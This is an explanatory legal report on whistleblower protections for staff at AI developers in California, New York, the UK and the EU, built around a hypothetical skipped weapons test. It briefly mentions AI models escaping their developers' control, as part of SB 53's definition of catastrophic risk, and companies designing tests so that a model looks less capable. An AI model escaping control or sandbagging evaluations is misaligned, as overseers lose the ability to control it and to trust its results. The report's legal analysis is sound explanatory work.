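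That difference matters because employees often believe what their contracts say. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that sweeping NDAs discourage whistleblowing even when they can't be enforced, because employees don't know that.

The rule also applies to private companies. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, notes that the SEC's whistleblower programme can cover a private company that has filed a Form D, the notice of a private share sale. But the rule's wording, "no person", applies whether or not a company has filed anything. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up any reward for reporting to the SEC.

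Sayidali and colleagues say the SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty against J.P. Morgan Securities. That case concerned agreements with the firm's clients, not its staff, and the penalty was far larger than most companies have paid.

The London researcher can report to the SEC from abroad, and can stay anonymous by using a lawyer. If original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects. A case like J.P. Morgan's could bring a reward of $1.8–5.4 million, while a case like Monolith's would bring no reward. In 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to a whistleblower living outside the United States.

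But the report has to concern securities law. Reporting the skipped test would qualify if the company had told investors that it tested every model, and probably wouldn't if it had told them nothing about testing. The rule also gives the researcher no clear right to sue, so only the SEC is likely to enforce it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders, so it now covers Anthropic's staff in the United States but not OpenAI's. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco who tells only a manager about investor fraud therefore has to rely on California law.

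### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), the whistleblowers alleged that the agreements contained harsh non-disparagement terms, made employees give up rewards that Congress had intended for whistleblowers, and required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

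If the agreements said this, the complaint had a strong claim under Rule 21F-17. A consent requirement lets the company block a report, or at least learn about it in advance, and the waiver of rewards closely resembles the term for which Monolith had paid a penalty the year before. OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement clauses that May, but this didn't fix either problem.

The complaint also used securities law to raise a safety concern, arguing that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues note that a company could avoid this kind of complaint by making no safety commitments.

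OpenAI has said that it does not "prohibit" employees from reporting to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues argue that this isn't clearly a promise not to punish employees who do, and doesn't appear to cover reports to Congress.

The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, and the SEC does not seem to have announced any action since. It investigates in private, so its silence doesn't mean it rejected the complaint.

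### Trade secrets and reports to government

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under American trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Wilson and colleagues add that a person can include the secret in a court filing if the court keeps the document sealed.

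If the Californian parent brought an American trade secret claim, the London researcher could therefore rely on this immunity for a confidential report to California's attorney general. The immunity wouldn't cover the same report to a British regulator, because the Act refers only to American officials. It also wouldn't cover disclosures to journalists, or warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

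The Act doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, so the parent company might sue over the NDA instead. The Act also offers little assurance of protection to people who take more documents than they need. In *Unum v Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of files and given them to his lawyer. The judge ordered him to return the files and refused to dismiss the case at the start, because it wasn't yet clear whether he had taken them only to report wrongdoing.

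Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their workers. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it can't claim extra damages or legal costs under the Act.

### Who can report a catastrophic risk under SB 53?

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report lawbreaking to a public authority or inside the company. SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds some protection for people who report a danger that isn't illegal.

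The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives this extra protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and injury or property loss caused by the theft of its weights.

It isn't clear how many people that covers. The Institute for Law & AI says a court might include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities would qualify on either reading, but an engineer who notices something alarming while using the model to write code might not.

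Contractors are not covered, although an earlier draft included them. Someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue that they are really an employee.

The employer must also have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. In January 2026, the Institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so. Other leading developers have presumably passed the threshold since, but an employee may not know how much computing power their company used.

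### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

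The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Under the Act, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage, even if it reaches $1 billion.

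These limits exclude some serious dangers. The Institute points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives across many separate incidents without meeting the single-incident test. The limits also exclude any cyberattack that a person directs, however large, and LawAI's example of a model that gives terrorists effective help with conventional explosives.

For rare disasters, though, SB 53 may protect whistleblowers better than British law does. It covers foreseeable and material risks even when the harm is unlikely. A 10% chance that a model will help to kill 1,000 people could well qualify in California, while a 60% chance that it will kill 20 people would not. Under the strict British reading of "likely", only the second would qualify.

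### Reporting a broken safety framework

Any employee covered by Californian law can report a breach of SB 53 to a public authority, whatever their job and without having to predict a catastrophe. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It also prohibits them from making materially misleading statements about doing so.

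This is by far the best route for reporting the skipped test if the framework promised that test, because a colleague in San Francisco could ignore the 50-person threshold. The company could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a developer never ran a test, there may be nothing to summarise, so the state may need an insider to tell it what is missing.

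### Channels and remedies

Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has the power to investigate. They can use the attorney general's hotline. SB 53 doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director accused in it. Only covered employees have a right to use this channel, though a sensible company would open it to its offices in London and Dublin too.

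SB 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. This fixed a weakness that LawAI had noticed in an earlier draft, which mentioned company rules and policies but not contracts. A company could have argued that an NDA with one employee was neither a rule nor a policy.

An employee who sues only has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. If the employee wins, the court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

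The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the framework. The company would probably have to pay far more in damages if an employee sued and won, but the employee would need the time and money to sue.

Reporting may also achieve little if the company has broken no law. The Institute says the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' reports, which should at least show whether employees are using the system.

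### New York's lower threshold

New York protects anyone who reasonably believes that their employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law applies to every industry, requires no minimum number of deaths, and covers former employees and individual contractors.

| What the worker reports to the authorities | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
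| A known flaw in the model is likely to kill one person | Not protected on this ground alone | Protected |
| There is a serious risk that the model will help to kill 1,000 people with a bioweapon | Protected for covered employees | Probably protected |
| The model gives effective help with conventional explosives | Not protected on this ground alone | Probably protected |
| The company broke the safety framework that SB 53 requires | Protected | Protected |
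| A contractor reports any of these | Not protected | Treated like an employee's report |

New York also protects someone who threatens to disclose a danger to a supervisor or public body, which could help an employee whose company retaliates before they send the report. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger.

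In practice, New York's law mainly helps staff who work in the New York offices of Californian developers.

### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law is designed for AI whistleblowers. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether they report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress.

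According to the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and go to federal court. They could get their jobs back, twice their lost pay, and damages. No employment contract or arbitration clause could remove these rights.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Amendment to the defence bill | Great American AI Act |
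|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | June 2026 | Draft published in June 2026 |
| Main sponsors | Grassley and five other senators | Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Whistleblower terms | Protects reports of danger as well as breaches of federal law | Nearly identical | Has its own protections |
| Effect on state AI laws | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place | Overrides them for three years |
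| Latest known stage | In a Senate committee | Proposed as an amendment | Led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act |

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker last updated in June 2026, lists no action on Grassley's bill since its referral to committee.

The annual defence bill offers a better chance because Congress nearly always passes one. MeriTalk reported that a House committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12. The House and Senate must still agree on a final text, and they often drop amendments in the process, so AI staff should check whether the whistleblower terms are in the version the president signs.

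The Great American AI Act is a broader plan for regulating AI that would temporarily override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which takes its audits and transparency reports from that larger draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The draft's whistleblower terms may not have carried over. In late August the bill was still waiting for a committee to consider it, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

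Overriding state law could leave whistleblowers worse off even if Congress gave them new federal rights. If SB 53 no longer required a company to follow its framework, skipping the test might break no American law, and an employee would have to prove a danger instead of a violation. MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption* describes a letter in which more than a dozen members of the whistleblower community urged Congress not to trade state AI laws for federal protection.

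Courts presume that American statutes don't apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so. So a new federal law might protect a San Francisco employee who reported the skipped test, but not the London researcher who reported the same thing.

### Should danger be enough?

Supporters of a danger test want to cover serious AI risks that no law yet forbids. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, also reject the compromise of protecting reports only when a company breaks its own policies, because it would give companies a reason to write weaker policies.

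SB 53 partly has this problem because it makes a developer's framework legally binding but leaves much of the detail to the developer. If a developer promises a biology test before internal use and skips it, its staff have something definite to report, but they have very little if it promised only to "consider appropriate evaluations."

Companies can reasonably object that "danger" is vague, and that employees might report a careful decision just because they disagree with it. To address concerns about trade secrets, LawAI suggests protecting only reports to a secure government office. Officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a weak report.

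The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is also less vague than it looks, because American courts have interpreted it for decades in cases about government employees. In *Chambers v Department of the Interior* (2010), the head of the US Park Police had told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A judge can therefore give weight to the scale of a possible epidemic even if its probability is well below 50%, but can reject a purely speculative fear.

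Grassley's bill refers to a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete these words. They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could cite any response, however superficial, in its defence. If managers said they would run the skipped test next quarter, the employee would have to guess whether a court would consider that appropriate.

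The bill also omits breaches of state law. An employee who reported only that the company had broken its SB 53 framework would have to rely on California law for protection, or show that the breach created a danger serious enough to meet the federal test.

### Outside testers

AI companies often let independent organisations test a model before release. Their staff might notice that a company has published only its best results or designed a test to make the model look less capable. Grassley's bill covers a developer's employees and contractors, but Gitau and colleagues say it would probably not protect these outside testers from retaliation by the developer.

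They propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and protecting organisations as well as individuals. This makes sense because a developer can't dismiss another organisation's employees but can cut off that organisation's access and future work. There is some precedent in *Lawson v FMR* (2014), where the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's contractors as well as its own staff.

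The main drawback is that developers might respond by letting in fewer testers. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a company may fairly remove a tester who breaks its terms. The law would need to distinguish that from removing a tester for finding an embarrassing result, and the timing of the removal would often be the best evidence of the reason.

### Does lost pay include equity?

Grassley's bill doesn't specify whether double back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data putting median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity, the salary is about $278,500 a year. Double back pay for one year would then be about $557,000 if equity is excluded, which only replaces what the engineer would have earned, and about $1,114,000 if equity is included.

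Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost stock options, but they worry that the amounts are speculative. In *Shah v Skillz*, a California court held that options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to list equity as part of back pay, and Sayidali and colleagues want it to name cancelling equity as a form of retaliation.

Private shares are difficult to value, but a recent tender offer provides a price that real buyers paid. Neither change would clearly help someone who keeps their shares but can't sell them. To protect that person, Congress would also need to name exclusion from a share sale as a form of retaliation.

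## When can an employee go to a journalist or publish?

California's SB 53 does not protect someone who takes a safety concern to a newspaper. British and EU law sometimes do, but the conditions are stricter than for a report to a regulator.

### The British tests

Section 43G of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers most disclosures to journalists, campaigners and the public. The disclosure must first meet the basic tests for any report, such as conveying information about a listed type of wrongdoing. The worker must then pass four more tests:

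1. They reasonably believe that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
2. They are not acting for personal gain.
3. At least one of these applies:
   - they reasonably believe that their employer will harm them if they report to it or to a prescribed person;
   - no prescribed person covers the problem, and they reasonably believe that telling the employer would probably lead to someone hiding or destroying the evidence; or
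   - they have already reported substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.
4. It is reasonable, in all the circumstances, to make the disclosure.

On the last point, a tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the wrongdoing is and whether it is likely to continue. It also asks whether the disclosure breaks the employer's promise of secrecy to someone else, such as a customer. If the worker reported the problem earlier, the tribunal looks at what the recipient did about it, or should have done, and whether the worker followed any procedure the employer had set.

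Section 43H removes the third test if the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious", so a worker can go straight to the press. The tribunal decides for itself how serious the wrongdoing was, and a worker who overestimated it, even honestly and reasonably, loses this protection.

The rule on personal gain applies under both sections. A researcher who gives a newspaper the facts without payment can be protected, but one who sells the story for £20,000 probably won't be, even if every word is true. A disclosure also loses protection if making it is a crime, which could affect someone who learned of a problem through classified government work.

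### The EU tests

Article 15 of the EU's whistleblowing directive sets out when a person may go public. The directive's basic tests for any report still apply. The person must also meet at least one of these conditions:

1. They reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
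3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

Koivula and Koch say the first condition covers people who have reported internally or externally. The directive's wording is stricter, because it requires a report to an authority even if the company has not responded to an internal one. Koivula and Koch also warn that countries have implemented the right to go public differently, often as a last resort.

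Unlike British law, the directive has no rule against personal gain and no general test of reasonableness.

### If nobody has reported the skipped test

Suppose that on 7 December the London researcher and the Dublin colleague are both thinking of calling a journalist, and neither has reported the skipped test to anyone.

The researcher would have to show that they expected retaliation or the loss of evidence. If the company demoted the last person who complained about testing, that is good evidence of likely retaliation, but a general impression that AI companies treat critics badly is not.

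The condition about lost evidence is awkward to use because it applies only if no prescribed person covers the problem. The company could argue that the Health and Safety Executive or the local council covers it.

The researcher could instead argue that the failure was exceptionally serious. Helping someone build a biological weapon would qualify, but the researcher knows only that nobody checked whether the model could do that. The argument would be much stronger if the previous model had given substantial help with building such a weapon and the company was about to release its successor to the public.

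The Dublin colleague could rely on imminent danger, since the company plans to release the model in the EU on 18 January without the test. The directive requires only grounds to believe that the breach "may" be such a danger, so a small chance of a catastrophe fits its wording better than the British wording, "likely". The company would reply that the AI Office still had six weeks to act. That argument would get weaker as the launch approached, but would be stronger if the company planned to use the model only internally.

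### After three months without an answer

Suppose both of them report the skipped test to the company on 7 December. The company acknowledges the reports a week later, and by 14 March they have heard nothing more.

The researcher met the third British test as soon as they made the internal report, because British law sets no waiting period. Calling a newspaper the next morning would probably still have been unreasonable, but after three months of silence about a weapons test, giving a short factual account to a specialist journalist would probably be reasonable. A tribunal might ask why the researcher didn't try a regulator first, and the researcher could answer that none of the regulators on the list had the expertise.

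The colleague is in a worse position, because three months of silence from the company is not enough under the directive. If they had also reported to the AI Office on 7 December and it had taken no appropriate action, they could probably go public in mid-March, or in June if the office had good reason to take six months. It therefore makes sense for someone in the EU to report to the company and the AI Office on the same day. If the company released the untested model in January, the colleague could also argue that the danger was now manifest.

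### Guja, Halet and freedom of expression

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and it can help people who fall just outside these rules. The leading case is *Guja v Moldova* (2008). The head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office gave a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case, and lost his job. The European Court of Human Rights held that his dismissal violated Article 10. It weighed six things:

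- whether he had another effective way to raise the matter
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the harm to his employer
- his motives
- the severity of the punishment

*Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) is more useful for AI staff because it concerned legal conduct. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accountancy firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European court decided by 12 votes to 5 that this violated his freedom of expression. It held that the public interest can extend to lawful conduct that is reprehensible or highly controversial, and that judges should weigh harm to others, such as PwC's clients, as well as to the employer.

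Under *Halet*, the London researcher would not have to show that any law required the test. They would have more trouble showing that other channels would have been ineffective. The Luxembourg courts accepted that only the media could have raised Halet's concern effectively, because the tax arrangements were a normal part of the firm's business. A company with a working safety hotline could argue that its staff have a better option than the media.

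The Convention binds governments, so the researcher can't sue a private company for breaking it. But the Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to take these judgments into account, and to interpret statutes in line with the Convention where possible. In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), the Supreme Court used the second duty to extend whistleblower protection to judges, who didn't fit the ordinary definition of "worker". A tribunal could use *Halet* to decide what is reasonable under section 43G, but would find it hard to ignore a clear condition such as the one on personal gain.

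The Convention binds every EU country too, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives freedom of expression at least as much protection. An Irish court would therefore have to consider *Guja* and *Halet* when interpreting the directive.

### What protects the journalist

Under section 10 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981, an English court can't order a journalist to name a source unless this is necessary in the interests of justice, for national security, or to prevent disorder or crime. The interests of justice can include a company's wish to find and sue a disloyal employee.

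The European Court of Human Rights has limited when courts can order journalists to name their sources. In 1989 a source told William Goodwin, a trainee reporter at *The Engineer*, that a software company was in financial trouble. English judges stopped the magazine from publishing the story, ordered Goodwin to identify the source and fined him £5,000 when he refused. In *Goodwin v UK* (1996), the European court held that the order to name the source violated Article 10, partly because the company already had an injunction that kept its plans secret.

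Documents can reveal a source even if the journalist says nothing. In *Interbrew v Financial Times* (2002), the Court of Appeal ordered five news organisations to hand over leaked takeover papers that might have shown who sent them. The organisations refused, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour.

Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has limited when EU governments can make journalists reveal their sources. A government needs a legal basis, an overriding reason of public interest, and approval from a judge or another independent authority.

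The journalist has not signed the company's NDA, so the company can't sue them for breaking it. The company can sue them for misusing information they knew to be confidential, but the journalist can use the same public-interest defence as the employee. In the EU, the journalist can also rely on the freedom of expression exception in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, even if the company did nothing wrong.

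An English court deciding whether to grant an injunction must consider how far the material is already public. In *PJS v News Group* (2016), the Supreme Court kept an injunction about a celebrity's private life even though foreign newspapers had published the story, because each new article would be a fresh intrusion. A company has no private life, so once a story is out it would probably be refused an injunction, as the government was over *Spycatcher*. A court might still stop the spread of test questions that only a few people had seen.

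The company has a better chance of getting an injunction before publication, and it often learns about the story in time because the reporter asks for comment. An interim injunction against one newspaper can also stop others from publishing, since an editor who knows about the order and deliberately defeats its purpose may be in contempt of court.

### How a company can find or sue the source

Source-protection law doesn't prevent a company from searching its own records. In 2017 the news site *The Intercept* showed a leaked document to the US National Security Agency to check that it was genuine. The agency found that six people had printed it. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from a work computer, and she was later imprisoned for the leak.

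Few people know about the skipped test, so a phrase like "a member of the testing team" could identify the researcher. The researcher should agree with the reporter beforehand on how the article will describe its source and whether the reporter will show any documents to the company.

Koivula and Koch advise people to use personal devices and encrypted messages because employers may monitor work accounts. They also say that photographing a work screen using a personal phone with Wi-Fi off is generally safer than taking a screenshot. This may make detection less likely, but it doesn't make the copying lawful. The London researcher could still be in breach of contract, while Article 21 of the directive might protect the Dublin colleague.

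If the company identifies the source, it may win a case against the source that it would lose against the newspaper, because only the source promised to keep the information secret. Anonymity can also make an employment claim harder to win, because the source has to show that the company punished them for the disclosure, which is difficult if they have denied making it.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

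Facebook, now Meta, dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed an exit agreement, which she quotes in her June 2026 court complaint against Meta. Under the agreement, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or her departure, and to settle disputes by arbitration. In return, the company promised not to issue disparaging statements about her.

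Wynn-Williams alleges that she signed under duress. She had two small children and was still recovering from life-threatening complications of childbirth. She says she had to sign to keep her family's health insurance and to claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on hotels and travel for executives, most of which Meta never repaid. Meta argues that she agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

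In 2024, former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams sent a 78-page report to the SEC. Her memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025, accused Facebook's leaders of sexual harassment and of trying to enter China by helping its government with censorship.

Meta began arbitration four days before the book was due out in the United States. An emergency arbitrator held a hearing on 11 March without Wynn-Williams, who says Meta had sent the notice to an email address it knew she no longer used. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the arbitrator found Meta would probably win and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without urgent relief. The order barred her from criticising Meta or promoting the book, and required her to retract earlier criticism where she could.

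The order applied whether or not Wynn-Williams believed her statements were true. For a company, this is a major advantage of a non-disparagement clause over a defamation claim, which fails if the statement is true. Meta called her book false and defamatory but, according to Wynn-Williams, has never sued for defamation.

The arbitrator could not stop the book, because its publishers had not signed the exit agreement. Macmillan said the order had "no impact" on it and that it would keep promoting the book (Fortune, 2025). *Careless People* became a number one *New York Times* bestseller, but its author turned down hundreds of invitations to talk about it, including interviews with CNN and the *New York Times*.

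The order also affected what she could tell legislators. On 31 March, the arbitrator refused to lift it and suggested that she could not have "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe", because they might repeat her criticisms in public. She testified at a US Senate hearing nine days later, and Meta declined to say whether it would seek a penalty. According to Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*, the order has barred her from engaging with the UK Parliament at all.

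British law, too, distinguishes between formal and informal evidence. Parliamentary privilege prevents a company from suing over evidence that a select committee has formally accepted, but a private conversation with an MP is much less protected. A researcher who wants to help a committee should therefore ask for a formal invitation.

According to Wynn-Williams, Meta claims $50,000 for each breach of the exit agreement. For each breach of the order, she says, it has asked for $1,500, plus its legal fees and anything she earned from the event. Louise Haigh, a British MP, said instead that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of the order.

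Meta sought these penalties after she spoke at British events about subjects such as AI and digital warfare. She says she never mentioned Meta or the book, and that one of Meta's lawyers attended an event and took photographs. In April 2026 a second arbitrator said she had probably breached the order if she appeared somewhere knowing that her presence would encourage sales of the book. The following month she sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales. Meta asked for further penalties, arguing that her silence had drawn attention to the book and that the other speakers were known critics of the company.

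Meta says that Wynn-Williams signed voluntarily and must keep her promise. Its spokesperson said that the company had dismissed her for "poor performance and toxic behavior", and that she had hidden the book from the company and avoided the usual fact-checking. Meta fairly points out that it paid for her promise and that she was a senior employee. But its spokesperson also said that the order "affirms" that the book should never have been published, although the arbitrator had made no finding about whether the book was true.

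PEN America, a writers' organisation, condemned the "weaponization of non-disparagement provisions". In June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026). In her motion to vacate the arbitrator's award, she argues that he exceeded his authority and violated the First Amendment, the American constitutional guarantee of free speech.

Wynn-Williams also argues that American labour law makes the clause unenforceable. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, notes that the National Labor Relations Board has ruled against overbroad clauses at Meta. But labour law excludes supervisors, so she has to show that she had no real authority over her staff.

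A judge heard both sides on 20 August, and the full arbitration hearing was due in October. Neither the court nor the arbitrator appears to have announced a final decision by early December 2026.

The London researcher would have some advantages that Wynn-Williams lacked. Wynn-Williams lives in London, but she signed an American agreement about an American job. Section 43J would limit what the researcher's promise to the British subsidiary could forbid. An English judge would also normally refuse to restrict publication at a hearing the researcher didn't know about, unless the company had taken all practicable steps to tell them about it.

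But the researcher could lose much of this protection by writing a paid memoir, because of the rule on personal gain. A memoir also tends to contain hundreds of criticisms that don't qualify as whistleblowing.

### The Project Skippy leak

According to the Future of Life Institute, sources anonymously gave *Business Insider* internal documents and Slack messages about xAI's "Project Skippy" for a July 2025 story. xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its model, Grok, to recognise emotions and expressions. Some employees worried about how the company might use their likenesses, because the consent forms gave it "perpetual" rights to their biometric data.

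Reporters could use the documents to check the story without naming anyone. The source was also hard to identify because it could have been any of more than 200 employees. The researcher would be much easier to identify after a leak about the skipped test.

The leak almost certainly broke xAI's confidentiality agreement, but the company doesn't seem to have sued anyone over it and had not responded publicly by late 2025. Anonymous sources can't easily press a company for an answer or testify to legislators, as Wynn-Williams did in the Senate. In the UK or EU, the employees could also have complained to a data protection regulator, which can demand an answer from the company.

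### What secrecy does to the news

Much of what the public knows about AI developers comes from anonymous sources. Six of the 13 signers of the "right to warn" letter withheld their names. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight unnamed people, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Eight sources are good evidence that something had changed, but readers couldn't judge what each had seen or whether any held a grudge.

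Secrecy terms also make it safer to give general warnings than to disclose specific facts. Jacob Coxon could tell millions of people that companies were gambling with their lives without revealing confidential information. A former colleague who knew that a particular model had failed a test would have to keep quiet, speak anonymously or risk a lawsuit. The public therefore hears many predictions about AI, which nobody can check yet, but few of the facts that would help people assess them.

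The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Like OpenAI's similar decision that May, this allows former staff to criticise the company but not to show confidential test results to a reporter.

Documents can make a story more precise. In January 2023, *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. The report relied on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four workers, who asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods. They worked for a contractor, Sama, and contractors' employees often have less money and legal protection than a developer's own engineers.

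Outside testers also depend on the developer's permission. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. Even with that disclosure, readers can't know what a tester left out, and a journalist who asks the tester for an independent view may be talking to someone bound by the same agreement.

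Ranking AI companies by their number of known incidents risks rewarding those that do the most to keep their staff quiet. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, NDA disputes or leaks at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Their staff may have had nothing to report, or they may have been too frightened to speak out.

### The case against leaks

Companies object that a partial leak can mislead. The papers in the *Interbrew* case seem to have mixed genuine information with false figures, and the story moved share prices. A genuine document can mislead too. A leaked schedule might show that the London company's testing team never ran the biological-weapons test but omit that a government laboratory had run an equivalent one.

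Leaks can also create dangers. An article that explains how to get past a model's safeguards helps people who want to misuse the model. Publishing the questions used to test models could ruin the test, because later models might learn the answers from their training data. After a leak, a company may be unable to defend itself fully without revealing even more.

These are good reasons not to post a folder of internal files online, but much weaker reasons to suppress a short account that a reporter has checked and put to the company before publication. If a government laboratory did test the model, the company can say so and give the date without revealing any of the questions. An employee who knew about that test might also want to correct the story, but would need the company's permission under the same NDA.

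## Do company reporting channels and legal protections work in practice?

A company can protect its staff better than the law requires, and the "right to warn" letter of June 2024 was an attempt to get AI companies to do so. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked them to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
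2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which they may also raise concerns with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

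The fourth request is the most demanding for companies, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that employees should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

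### What five companies promise

Companies have moved furthest on the first request. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped non-disparagement clauses from their standard exit terms in 2024. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy added that anyone still offered such a clause could raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause existed. Meta took the opposite approach when it pursued Sarah Wynn-Williams over her memoir.

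The table summarises what the five companies have published about their channels and about criticism.

| Company | How staff can report | Who handles the report | Position on non-disparagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To managers, human resources, lawyers or an anonymous hotline | The company | Dropped from standard exit papers |
| Anthropic | Anonymously, if they think the company has broken its safety policy | The executive responsible for that policy, or board members if the report concerns that executive | Dropped from severance agreements |
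| Google DeepMind | Through Google's helpline, which accepts anonymous reports | Google | Apparently no comparable promise |
| Meta | Through a company reporting line, which accepts anonymous reports | The company | Still enforces at least one clause |
| xAI | To government agencies, about imminent threats to public safety | The agency | Apparently no comparable promise |

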